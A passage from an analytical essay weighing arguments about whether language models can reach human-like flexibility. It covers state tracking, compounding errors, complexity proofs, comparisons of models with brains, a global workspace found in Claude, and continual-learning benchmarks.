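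How the digits are laid out matters too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) describes a network with only 321 weights that does long multiplication when the digits are in a two-dimensional grid. The grid helps because each step then needs only neighbouring cells. That network isn't a transformer, so the result doesn't show that a transformer would learn equally well from a grid. But Quanta reports a similar effect in a transformer learning to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained it on numbers of up to 20 digits and gave it extra information about each digit's place. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with about 3 per cent without the extra information.

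Another explanation is that models have learned the method but carry it out imprecisely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many mistakes to small errors in attention when the input contains many similar tokens, such as a long row of digits. Its formula matched the observed error rates in several tasks, including some in which the instructions spelled out the method. If this explanation is right, the remedy is more accurate attention or a better input layout.

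*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that transformers trained on the ball problem consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements, as described above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined rearrangements. Chance largely determined which method a network learned, and the method sometimes made a big difference on long sequences. So two networks with the same architecture can have different weaknesses.

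*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives different architectures the same training, which allows a comparison that the lists of failures in the previous section did not. It sorts tracking problems into four levels, which can be illustrated with a receptionist at a dental practice. At the lowest level, she records a date of birth once and never changes it. At the second, she replaces an appointment time with a new one. At the third, she moves an appointment to an hour after its previous time. At the highest, she swaps two patients' appointments.

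Small transformers trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes never fully learned the top level, even at those lengths. Networks with a newer recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, learned it completely, and the best version still worked on sequences roughly ten times longer. This is good evidence that the transformer architecture causes a weakness when the model has to answer without written steps.

But a better architecture wasn't enough. A language model with seven billion weights that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet, trained on ordinary text, did no better than chance on top-level problems of any length. Some setting of its weights could have solved them, but ordinary training hadn't produced it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) likewise points out that earlier results about expressive power don't predict which patterns transformers will learn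 to handle at greater lengths. In its example, strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look almost as hard as strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but transformers' ability to handle longer strings can differ sharply between the two.

### Whether flexibility needs an exact answer

Under these theorems, a model solves a problem only if it gets every case right at every input length. Hardly anything people do at work meets that standard. A receptionist who hears a hundred appointment swaps read aloud will lose track, but nobody would call her inflexible for it. She would write the appointments down, and a model does the same when it uses chain of thought or a notes file.

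The problems that *The Parallelism Tradeoff* lists as beyond a single pass include checking whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, and planning in general. No known method solves every large case of either problem in a reasonable time on any computer, so people must rely on methods that work on the cases they usually meet.

But exact tracking does matter for some jobs, most clearly programming. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also examined short Python functions, counting the points in a run at which changing one variable could change the final output. That count tends to be low for the two easier levels of tracking and high for the two harder ones. It was often very high or very low in the Python functions, so real programs seem to involve a good deal of the harder kinds of tracking.

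The same paper tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All were strong on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A sceptic can fairly cite this as a weakness of models from autumn 2026, but not as a limit on what they could express, because a model that wrote down the state after each change would need only about as many written steps as there are changes. A person would also need paper to keep track through 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. A model that can run code could do the tracking with a few lines of Python, so the weakness should matter much less in practice than it does in these tests.

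### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has a simpler argument against language models. It treats each token like a move in the Tower of Hanoi, with a small chance of being wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the version that LeCun put forward in 2023. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance of getting through n steps without one is

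(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, a model will complete 100 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 1,000 steps almost never.

If the model checks each step and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and 100 steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A thousand steps succeed about 37 per cent of the time, the same as 100 steps without checking. Raising that to 90 per cent would require repairing 99 errors in 100. Checking therefore lets a model do tasks that are ten or a hundred times as long, though errors still accumulate.

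Both calculations assume that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the task. The second also assumes that the check never spoils a correct step. If it wrongly changed 1 per cent of correct steps, the chance of completing 100 steps would drop to about 33 per cent, which is worse than not checking. Checks also catch some kinds of error better than others. If the dental practice's model has misread the rule about small children, it could check every bill ten times and still charge the wrong people. A slip in adding up a bill is much easier to catch, because the model probably won't make the same slip twice.

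Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model of this, in which the chance of failure at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the error rate when every earlier step has been correct, and c measures how much earlier errors raise that rate. Nobody has fitted q and c to real models, but if both were 1 per cent, the chance of an error would rise to about 2.7 per cent by step 100. The chance of completing all 100 steps without an error would still be 37 per cent, because such a run has no earlier errors to raise the rate. However, a model that had made an error would be less likely to recover.

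*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes something similar in multiplication. Models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, even though that digit is easy to find because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. They got it right more often when the earlier digits of the answer were correct, although it doesn't depend on them. One possible explanation is that a wrong digit makes the text resemble text that contains wrong answers, and the model continues in the same style.

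The most important assumption is that errors can't be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by assuming that later tokens never bring an output back closer to the correct one. That is reasonable when every token is graded, as with the digits of a product. It poorly describes a chain of thought in which a model tries an approach, reaches a contradiction and starts again, because only the final answer counts.

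Evidence from long tasks fits this distinction. In the state-tracking tests, where the model gets no feedback on its errors, accuracy falls as the sequence gets longer. The models of mid-2025 likewise failed at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a wrong move has visible effects, and the best models now finish almost all of the games, over hundreds of moves. Models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, have also grown quickly, which would be strange if the architecture fixed the error rate per step.

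LeCun's calculation would apply equally to an accountant who made a mistake in one entry out of a hundred. Accountants catch such mistakes by reconciling their totals and asking colleagues to check their work. The calculation would justify predicting a permanent gap only if models can't learn to check themselves as well as people do, which it doesn't establish.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

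The most ambitious proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), is meant to show that no method, transformers included, can feasibly learn human-like cognition from data.

1. Describe human behaviour as a collection of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Some pairs are more common than others.
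2. Imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples from this collection as time allows and may use any learning method she likes. She has to produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person.
3. Make her job easier by accepting a program that chooses human-like behaviour only somewhat more often than guessing would.
4. Prove that a method that always managed this in a reasonable time could also solve a problem that is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.
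5. Almost all experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. So, they conclude, the engineer has no feasible method either.

They infer that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" that may look like human minds but don't capture how people think.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof is about different pairs in step 4 than in step 1. The introduction is about the pairs that humans actually produce, but the proof in the appendix is about any collection of pairs from which a computer can quickly generate examples. It shows that no fast method works for every such collection, but this doesn't imply that no fast method works for the human one.

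In a talk reported by the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij stated the theorem with a qualification, that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy's objection is largely that real learners do come with assumptions, some of which may suit human behaviour well. For example, a clerk learning an office's filing system from examples has no quick method that works for every possible system, because the letters could be filed by a secret code. But most offices file by name or date, and a clerk who expects this will learn the system quickly. Human behaviour might be more like the secret code, but van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that, and they would first need a mathematical description of what makes human behaviour special.

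He claims only that this proof doesn't rule out AI learning to behave like people, not that he has proved it can. His objection seems right. Current language models also give a practical reason to doubt the conclusion, because step 3 requires only something better than guessing, and they already predict what people will write far better than guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of human behaviour, or that the difficulty appears only as situations get more complicated. But then they would need evidence about human behaviour in particular, which the theorem doesn't provide.

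If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would also make it hard to explain how brains learn. Children learn much of how to behave from examples, in far less time than a search through all the possibilities would take. The obvious explanation is that evolution gave them helpful assumptions to start with. Evolution's success shows that a learner with suitable assumptions can exist, but not that engineers will find similar ones soon, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

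Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make an even stronger claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human beings are complex systems and no model we can create, with or without computers, captures how such systems behave. They also argue that machines will never cope with open-ended, non-ergodic environments (roughly, those whose past statistics aren't a reliable guide to their future).

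It might still be possible to build something as flexible as a person even if nobody can model a person accurately. A pocket calculator does an accountant's sums without modelling the accountant. People also have to learn from the past and then act in a future that may be different. If unpredictable environments make flexibility impossible for machines, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why they don't make it impossible for people.

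## Arguing from differences between models and brains

People set the standard in this forecast, and people have brains, so sceptics often look for something in the brain that language models lack. They have proposed feedback loops, a body, and connections that keep changing throughout life. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human brains have feature F.
2. Flexibility requires F.
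3. Present language models lack F.
4. Future language models will lack both F and any functional equivalent, which is a different mechanism that does the same job.

The conclusion that no language model will ever match human flexibility follows only if the second premise means that flexibility requires F or a functional equivalent. If only F itself would do, the fourth premise wouldn't need to mention equivalents. On that reading, the second and fourth premises are enough to prove the conclusion. The first and third only provide evidence for them, since F may matter if brains have it, and later models may lack F if present ones do.

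The first and third premises are usually the easiest to support. Neuroscientists have good evidence that brains have many of the proposed features, and engineers can often check a model's design for them. But even strong evidence for these two premises may do little to support the other two.

### The two difficult premises

The second premise is hard to support because nearly all the evidence comes from animals, which share many features. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, observe that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and they hypothesise that general intelligence requires one. But all of those agents also eat, grow old and consist of living cells. Finding out which shared features matter would require a flexible system that lacks some of them, or an explanation of what each feature contributes. Fellous and colleagues' explanation,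 that acting on the world gives an agent experience it needs to adapt, is a better argument than their list of examples.

A machine can also provide evidence against the second premise without resembling a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, illustrate this with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling put two kinds of token on a grid and moved a token whenever fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. The tokens ended up segregated. Real cities are nothing like this grid, but the result gave people a reason to doubt that segregation requires strong prejudice. In the same way, a language model that learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules should lower our confidence that learning grammar requires such rules, but only somewhat, because the model may have read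 thousands of times more words than a child hears.

The fourth premise is itself a forecast. Nobody can establish it by examining today's models, because it concerns what engineers will build and what training will produce. Suppose a sceptic gives the second premise a 60 per cent chance of being true. She also thinks that, if it is true, there is a 30 per cent chance that no language model will have F or an equivalent by 2035. The argument then gives a gap in 2035 a probability of at least

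0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The true probability could be higher, since models might fall short for some other reason. But most of her uncertainty is about what engineers will do in the next decade, so learning more about the brain would hardly reduce it.

### Recurrence

Recurrence is feedback that returns brain activity to earlier stages of processing. It is a good test of the argument because the difference between brains and models is large here, and proofs about single passes show that this difference matters for at least some problems.

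The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe strong evidence for the first premise in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. When someone becomes aware of something they see, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. It also strengthens activity in the circuits that first picked up the stimulus. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, sustain this response. If the stimulus is too weak to reach awareness, the activity stays local and soon dies away.

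Dehaene and Naccache consider this kind of self-sustaining activity "largely absent" from transformers, which supports the third premise. But they add that a transformer's layers run one after another, so depth may partly substitute for time, and that each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, which forms a kind of loop. Whether that loop is functionally equivalent to recurrence depends on which of recurrence's several functions it has to perform.

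The simplest job of recurrence is to allow more steps of computation. Chain of thought does this, and so does looping a model's layers. Geiping's experimental model, which loops its layers, shows that a text model with real recurrence can be built, but not that looped models will compete with the best transformers.

Another job is to carry a detailed state from one moment to the next, and chain of thought is a poorer substitute for this. When a transformer writes a token, later positions can use attention to read the vectors behind it, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 128,000 bits, though the model surely doesn't use all of it. The model can write more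 tokens to compensate, but a written description can still lose detail. Looping the layers avoids this bottleneck while the model works on a single token.

Feedback also lets the brain revise an earlier interpretation. In the sentence "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to reinterpret it when they reach the end. A transformer that generates text computes its vectors for "man" before it reaches "the boat" and never changes them. But its vectors at later positions can still encode that "man" is the verb, and it can write this out in a chain of thought, so it may reach the same reading as a person.

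Finally, the brain stays active when nobody is asking it anything, whereas a transformer computes nothing between requests. A receptionist may realise on the bus home that she has booked two patients into the same slot. A harness could catch the same mistake by running the dental practice's model every evening to check the day's bookings, but only if somebody had thought to schedule that check. One could test whether a model with a general instruction to review the day's work would find as many unexpected problems as a person does.

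Software can also provide other feedback loops, such as the OpenAI settings that returned GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning to the model. The fourth premise therefore already looks doubtful for recurrence. Substitutes exist for several of the functions recurrence serves, and engineers have built both looped models and models that combine attention with recurrent layers. A sceptic would have a stronger argument if they picked one function, such as carrying a detailed state forward, and argued that flexibility depends on performing it much better than any of these substitutes can.

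### A workspace that nobody designed

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has a global workspace, which makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Someone who hears the word "France" can use it to name a capital, remember a holiday or decide what to cook. According to the theory, she can do any of these because the idea has reached the workspace, where the process for each can use it. Routine processing, such as keeping her balance, goes on without the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a neural version of the theory, in which recurrent loops sustain whatever is in the workspace.

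A global workspace would be a natural choice for F, since it is thought to let people combine their abilities for new tasks. The transformer architecture has no component designated as one. But in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had developed something that performs many of the same functions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that it emerged during training and that nobody designed it.

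Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for ideas that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the vector at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing each token, at that point or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

token scores = W × J × h

Here h is the vector at that layer, J is the average effect of small changes in h on the final layer's vectors, and W is the model's own conversion of a final vector into token scores. Averaging over 1,000 passages of text makes J reflect a general readiness to output a token rather than the quirks of one passage. Each token has a direction in the model's activity, and typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that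 combinations of so few directions can represent. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in that activity.

They then changed what was in the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate idea, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time.

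A workspace should also make one idea available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different things, including the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. This is good evidence that different operations can read the same representation, but the swap failed often enough to suggest that the lens misses part of what the model uses. It failed most often when the original idea was only weakly present in the J-space.

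The clearest result shows a difference between routine and flexible work. After the model had processed a passage in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information was evidently in more than one place in the model, and only some tasks relied on the copy in the J-space.

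When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space entirely, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. It became much worse at analogies, summaries and problems that needed an intermediate step. Its performance on grade-school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They think the written steps held what the J-space would otherwise have held. If they are right, chain of thought serves some of the functions of an internal workspace, much as paper does for people.

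This result weakens the argument from brains. Someone who looked only at the architecture would have concluded that models lack a workspace, so the absence of a component from the design doesn't show that a trained model lacks that component's function. The result also gives a reason to doubt that workspace functions require recurrence, because the sharing that Gurnee and colleagues observed happens within a single pass through the layers.

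In some respects, the model only partly resembles the brain. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised modules for the workspace to connect. They did find something like the brain's sudden, all-or-nothing response. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend in proportion, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. They don't claim that this matches the brain's competition for entry to the workspace. The lens is also approximate and finds only ideas that correspond to single tokens.

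The argument could also be circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. Suppressing the J-space would then spare automatic tasks by definition. The result is informative only for tasks that people would have classified as routine or flexible beforehand. Continuing a Spanish passage and naming a Spanish author seem to qualify, but an odd-one-out puzzle, which the model could still solve after the suppression, is a less obvious case.

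Anthropic makes the model it studied, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* makes clear that it invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. Their enthusiasm carries some weight because they know the theory well, but a match with Claude also supports their theory. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* is much more critical, arguing that experiments on language models are very hard to control, that the paper will probably never go through peer review, and that the J-space is a poor way to track consciousness. The difficulty of controlling experiments matters a great deal here, while the objection about consciousness matters less because a model could use a workspace flexibly without being conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders still need to repeat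 the main experiments on several models.

Even if every result holds up, a workspace isn't enough for human flexibility. The experiments used Claude models released up to early 2026, when every leading model scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness caused some of that failure, but it would be odd to say those models had human flexibility just because they had a J-space.

### When model activity resembles brain activity

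Optimists mirror the sceptics' argument. They say that brains are flexible and that language models process language much as brains do, so models are on their way to human flexibility. The evidence for the similarity is fairly good, at least for people listening to stories.

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used recordings of the magnetic fields from three people's brains as they listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They gave the same text to 22 models. For each of nine layers in each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the model's activity from the brain's activity at each moment around a word. They scored the formula by the correlation between its predictions and the model's actual activity on words they had not used for fitting.

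Deeper layers of the models best matched later responses in the brain. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. In a family of eight models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest, which could be due to chance, to 0.96 in the largest. In another model, it rose from 0.19 with no preceding text to 0.93 with 1,000 words. Untrained networks showed no such pattern.

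Two models that weren't standard transformers, including one with recurrent layers, showed the same order of processing, which makes it harder to argue that this order requires recurrence. But a correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because it measures whether two sequences run in the same direction. It would be just as high if the nine layers' best matches were only a millisecond apart, provided they came in the right order. The sequences could also differ in what happens at each stage.

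Feghhi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that scores comparing models with brains may reflect simpler features that both share. For instance, if activity in both changes with a word's length or its place in the sentence, a formula could link the two even if the model and the brain handled the story's meaning in completely different ways. Raugel and colleagues found that untrained networks given the same words matched the brain very poorly, which counts against explanations that need only the raw input. They also found the same order of processing for the most surprising words as for the most predictable ones, so predictability alone doesn't explain the order. Neither check rules out simple features that a network picks up in training, such as which words have related meanings. A stricter test would first predict as much brain activity as possible from simple features, then measure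 how much the model's deeper layers add to the prediction.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found a similar problem with Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers reported that this training made its internal activity more like that of human brains. Da Pelo and colleagues got comparable predictions on one of the main tasks from models without this training that were only given information about the task. Models without the training could also match brain scans closely. The resemblance might come from the structure of the task, which people and models both have to follow, rather than from a shared method.

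They call it the ascription fallacy to infer that a machine uses human-like mechanisms because it gets human-level results. They object to using such models to explain human thought. This doesn't imply that a machine with different mechanisms must perform worse, and they mention that aeroplanes fly without working like birds. So the optimists' argument from similarity also needs a second premise, that whatever models share with brains is enough for flexibility. Following an audiobook in roughly the right order isn't enough, since people can do that and still adapt badly to a new job.

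### Does a method have to be human?

Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model's successful method can't be general if it differs from the one people use. Suppose a model has learned a way to add any two numbers that differs from the one children learn at school. Millière and Rathkopf think the model can add, because what matters is whether its method works on new sums.

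One objection is that human thought is the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks with language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. Researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for, but they shouldn't treat a feature of the human version as a requirement just because that version was studied first.

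In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) replies to Chen and colleagues, who judge both people and language models by their behaviour. He argues that we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do, but that we do have one for what language models do. We know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens, and in his view this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour. He doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence in principle, but he thinks that establishing it would take behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain.

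He is right that knowing how a system works can change what its successes prove. If we discovered that a model had memorised an exam, we would stop treating its mark as evidence of understanding. But "it predicts tokens" is too general to change what a success proves. It is true of both GPT-4, which managed to switch rules in Kennedy and Nowak's card test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which mostly didn't, so we can't use it to predict success or failure on the next task.

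Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a related point in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* by calling humans "just next-child producers". Evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures who write operas, which shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact, because our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of text.

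No physical system could meet Vannacci's condition once we understood how it worked, either. If neuroscientists eventually explained every human action in terms of neurons, people would still be just as able to organise a raffle. Vannacci could answer that the word "intelligent" applies to people whatever neuroscientists discover, because the concept came from people. That may be reasonable, but it wouldn't help anyone predict whether a model will cope with an unfamiliar job.

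### When a different mechanism predicts different behaviour

Suppose two receptionists both tell callers that the dentist doesn't work on Fridays. One answers from memory, and the other checks the calendar every time. They give the same answer until the dentist starts working on Fridays, when the one who answers from memory gets it wrong. Someone who knew how each receptionist worked could have predicted the mistake.

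A difference between models and brains is useful to a forecaster if it identifies cases where the two should give different results. Suppose a model has memorised every sum of two numbers up to 999. It will get 472 + 385 right, but it has no memorised answer to 4,721 + 385. Now suppose a second model adds from left to right and corrects the carries afterwards, while a child starts from the right. If both carry out their methods correctly, they will agree on every sum, so this difference gives no reason to expect the model to fail.

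Mechanisms can also differ in which resource limits them. A transformer answering in a single pass is limited by its number of layers, as when it tracks the swapped balls. That limit is much less useful for predicting what a model can do when it can write out intermediate steps, and almost useless for predicting whether it can write a tactful letter.

Sceptics who appeal to the brain should therefore say which new task a model will fail because it lacks the missing feature, and what would happen if someone supplied a substitute. For a workspace, the task might be linking two things across a delay. Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment of this kind, in which the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap between the two words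 was longer, but not when they were adjacent, as expected if a workspace is needed to link things across a delay.

The same approach could reveal cases where models do better. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, some critics argue that language models are irrelevant to the study of human language, citing evidence that models learn artificial languages with unnatural rules as easily as real ones, whereas human infants struggle with them. If the evidence is right, models can learn a wider range of languages than a child can.

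## Three differences examined: learning after training, learning from little data, and having a body

Brains keep learning throughout life, seem to need much less data than language models do, and have bodies. Sceptics often cite these differences, and each implies failures that testers can look for. A model that can't learn after training should be no better at a job after six months than after a week. One that needs enormous amounts of data should do badly at work that few people have written about. If flexibility requires a body, models should fail at tasks that depend on how physical things behave.

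### Learning after training

Some people lose their internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk at all. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the start-up Oak Lab, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that they can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. They replace a method that had worked since infancy without forgetting how to cook or read.

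Neural networks are bad at learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for every task, so changing them for a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It soon could no longer do the sums it had learned first.

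In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that brains use two learning systems to keep new learning from overwriting old knowledge. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new events quickly, while the cortex learns slowly from many experiences. The hippocampus then replays recent events to the cortex, partly during sleep, and the cortex absorbs them in small steps that leave older knowledge intact. This theory, called complementary learning systems, fits the case of Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus in 1953 to treat epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and remember his youth, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events.

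A language model in ordinary use is in a similar position. In-context learning is fast, like learning in the hippocampus, and the weights, like the cortex, hold general knowledge acquired slowly. But what the model learns in context normally doesn't change its weights. Engineers can address this by keeping more of the history in the input, having the model write notes, or updating the weights.

Changing the weights is the closest of these to what the cortex does. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tried it on small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, and trained the model on one after another. Then they asked about the first nineteen. Some questions required using a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid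 nitrogen. (It couldn't, because the cold would melt it.)

When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1 per cent of these questions correctly. When the training used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings and consequences, it answered 46 per cent correctly. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, and varied the method for each separately.

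| How the model learned the first fact | Correct answers about it if the ten later facts were repeated statements | Correct answers about it if the ten later facts were varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Some of the forgetting was a failure to use knowledge that the model had not completely lost. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still assigned a plain statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before training. Typically, 69 per cent of the original increase in log probability remained.

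An employer would not accept a receptionist who forgot half of what she learned after twenty facts. The original model did much better when the relevant fact was in its input, answering 91 per cent of questions correctly, though under more lenient marking. These were small models, and most of the invented facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, so a larger model learning more plausible facts might forget less.

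Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested what leading models can learn without any change to their weights. In one task, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A model that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the tables change their names, and some of what it learned becomes wrong. The benchmark measures improvement as

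gain = (score with experience − score without it) ÷ (maximum score − score without it)

If a model scores 40 out of 100 without using its earlier experience and 55 when it can use it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent. This measure separates how much the model learns on the job from how good it was at the start.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 per cent, when it kept its whole history in its input. It gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. Models often stuck to mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, which is a serious weakness in anything meant to be flexible. The maximum in the formula is the best possible score, which a person wouldn't necessarily reach, so a gain of 25 per cent doesn't mean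 the model learned a quarter as much as a person would have.

A model can't keep the whole history in its context window forever, because the window is finite and long inputs take a lot of computation. Notes last longer, but according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), searchable stores of notes get worse as outdated and low-quality entries pile up. If the dental practice's file contains last year's rule about late cancellations, this year's rule and a half-finished discussion of grandmothers, the model may retrieve the wrong one. The survey concludes that these systems need ways to forget on purpose. One such system, MemoryBank, uses a forgetting curve modelled on human memory.

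A model can also forget without any change to its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the small model Qwen3-8B, which learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions rather than its weights, improved the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

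The ranking changed when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 while keeping the ones that hadn't. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely answers match the correct ones. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. No method did well at everything. A person can usually learn that a café has moved without becoming less sure where the library is, but none of these methods does that reliably, at least with a small model.

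The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are closer to ordinary work. More than 50 specialists wrote the 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and a system has to pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

These results could mean that the system can't learn from experience, but a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would explain them almost as well, and more simply. With that chance, it would finish all five levels about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵) and clear about 46 per cent of the levels overall. If the later levels are harder, a steady 75 per cent would suggest that experience was helping. To find out whether it helps, one would need to give the system the later levels without the earlier experience,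 as Asawa and colleagues do with their questions.

#### Sutton's case, and a reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and Javed's partner at Oak Lab, thinks language models' inability to learn on the job is a basic defect. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that intelligence means achieving goals, and that an agent learns to do this by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Language models instead learn what people said in various situations. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. In ordinary use, a model gets no signal about whether its output was right, so it has nothing to learn from. It can output a guess about how a person will reply, but the model doesn't change if the guess is wrong.

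In the 2026 interview, Sutton and Javed add what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. On this view, more pretraining can't solve the problem, because no training set could cover every dental practice. Sutton finds it strange that anyone would claim PhD-level expertise for systems that have stopped learning, since "their weights never change."

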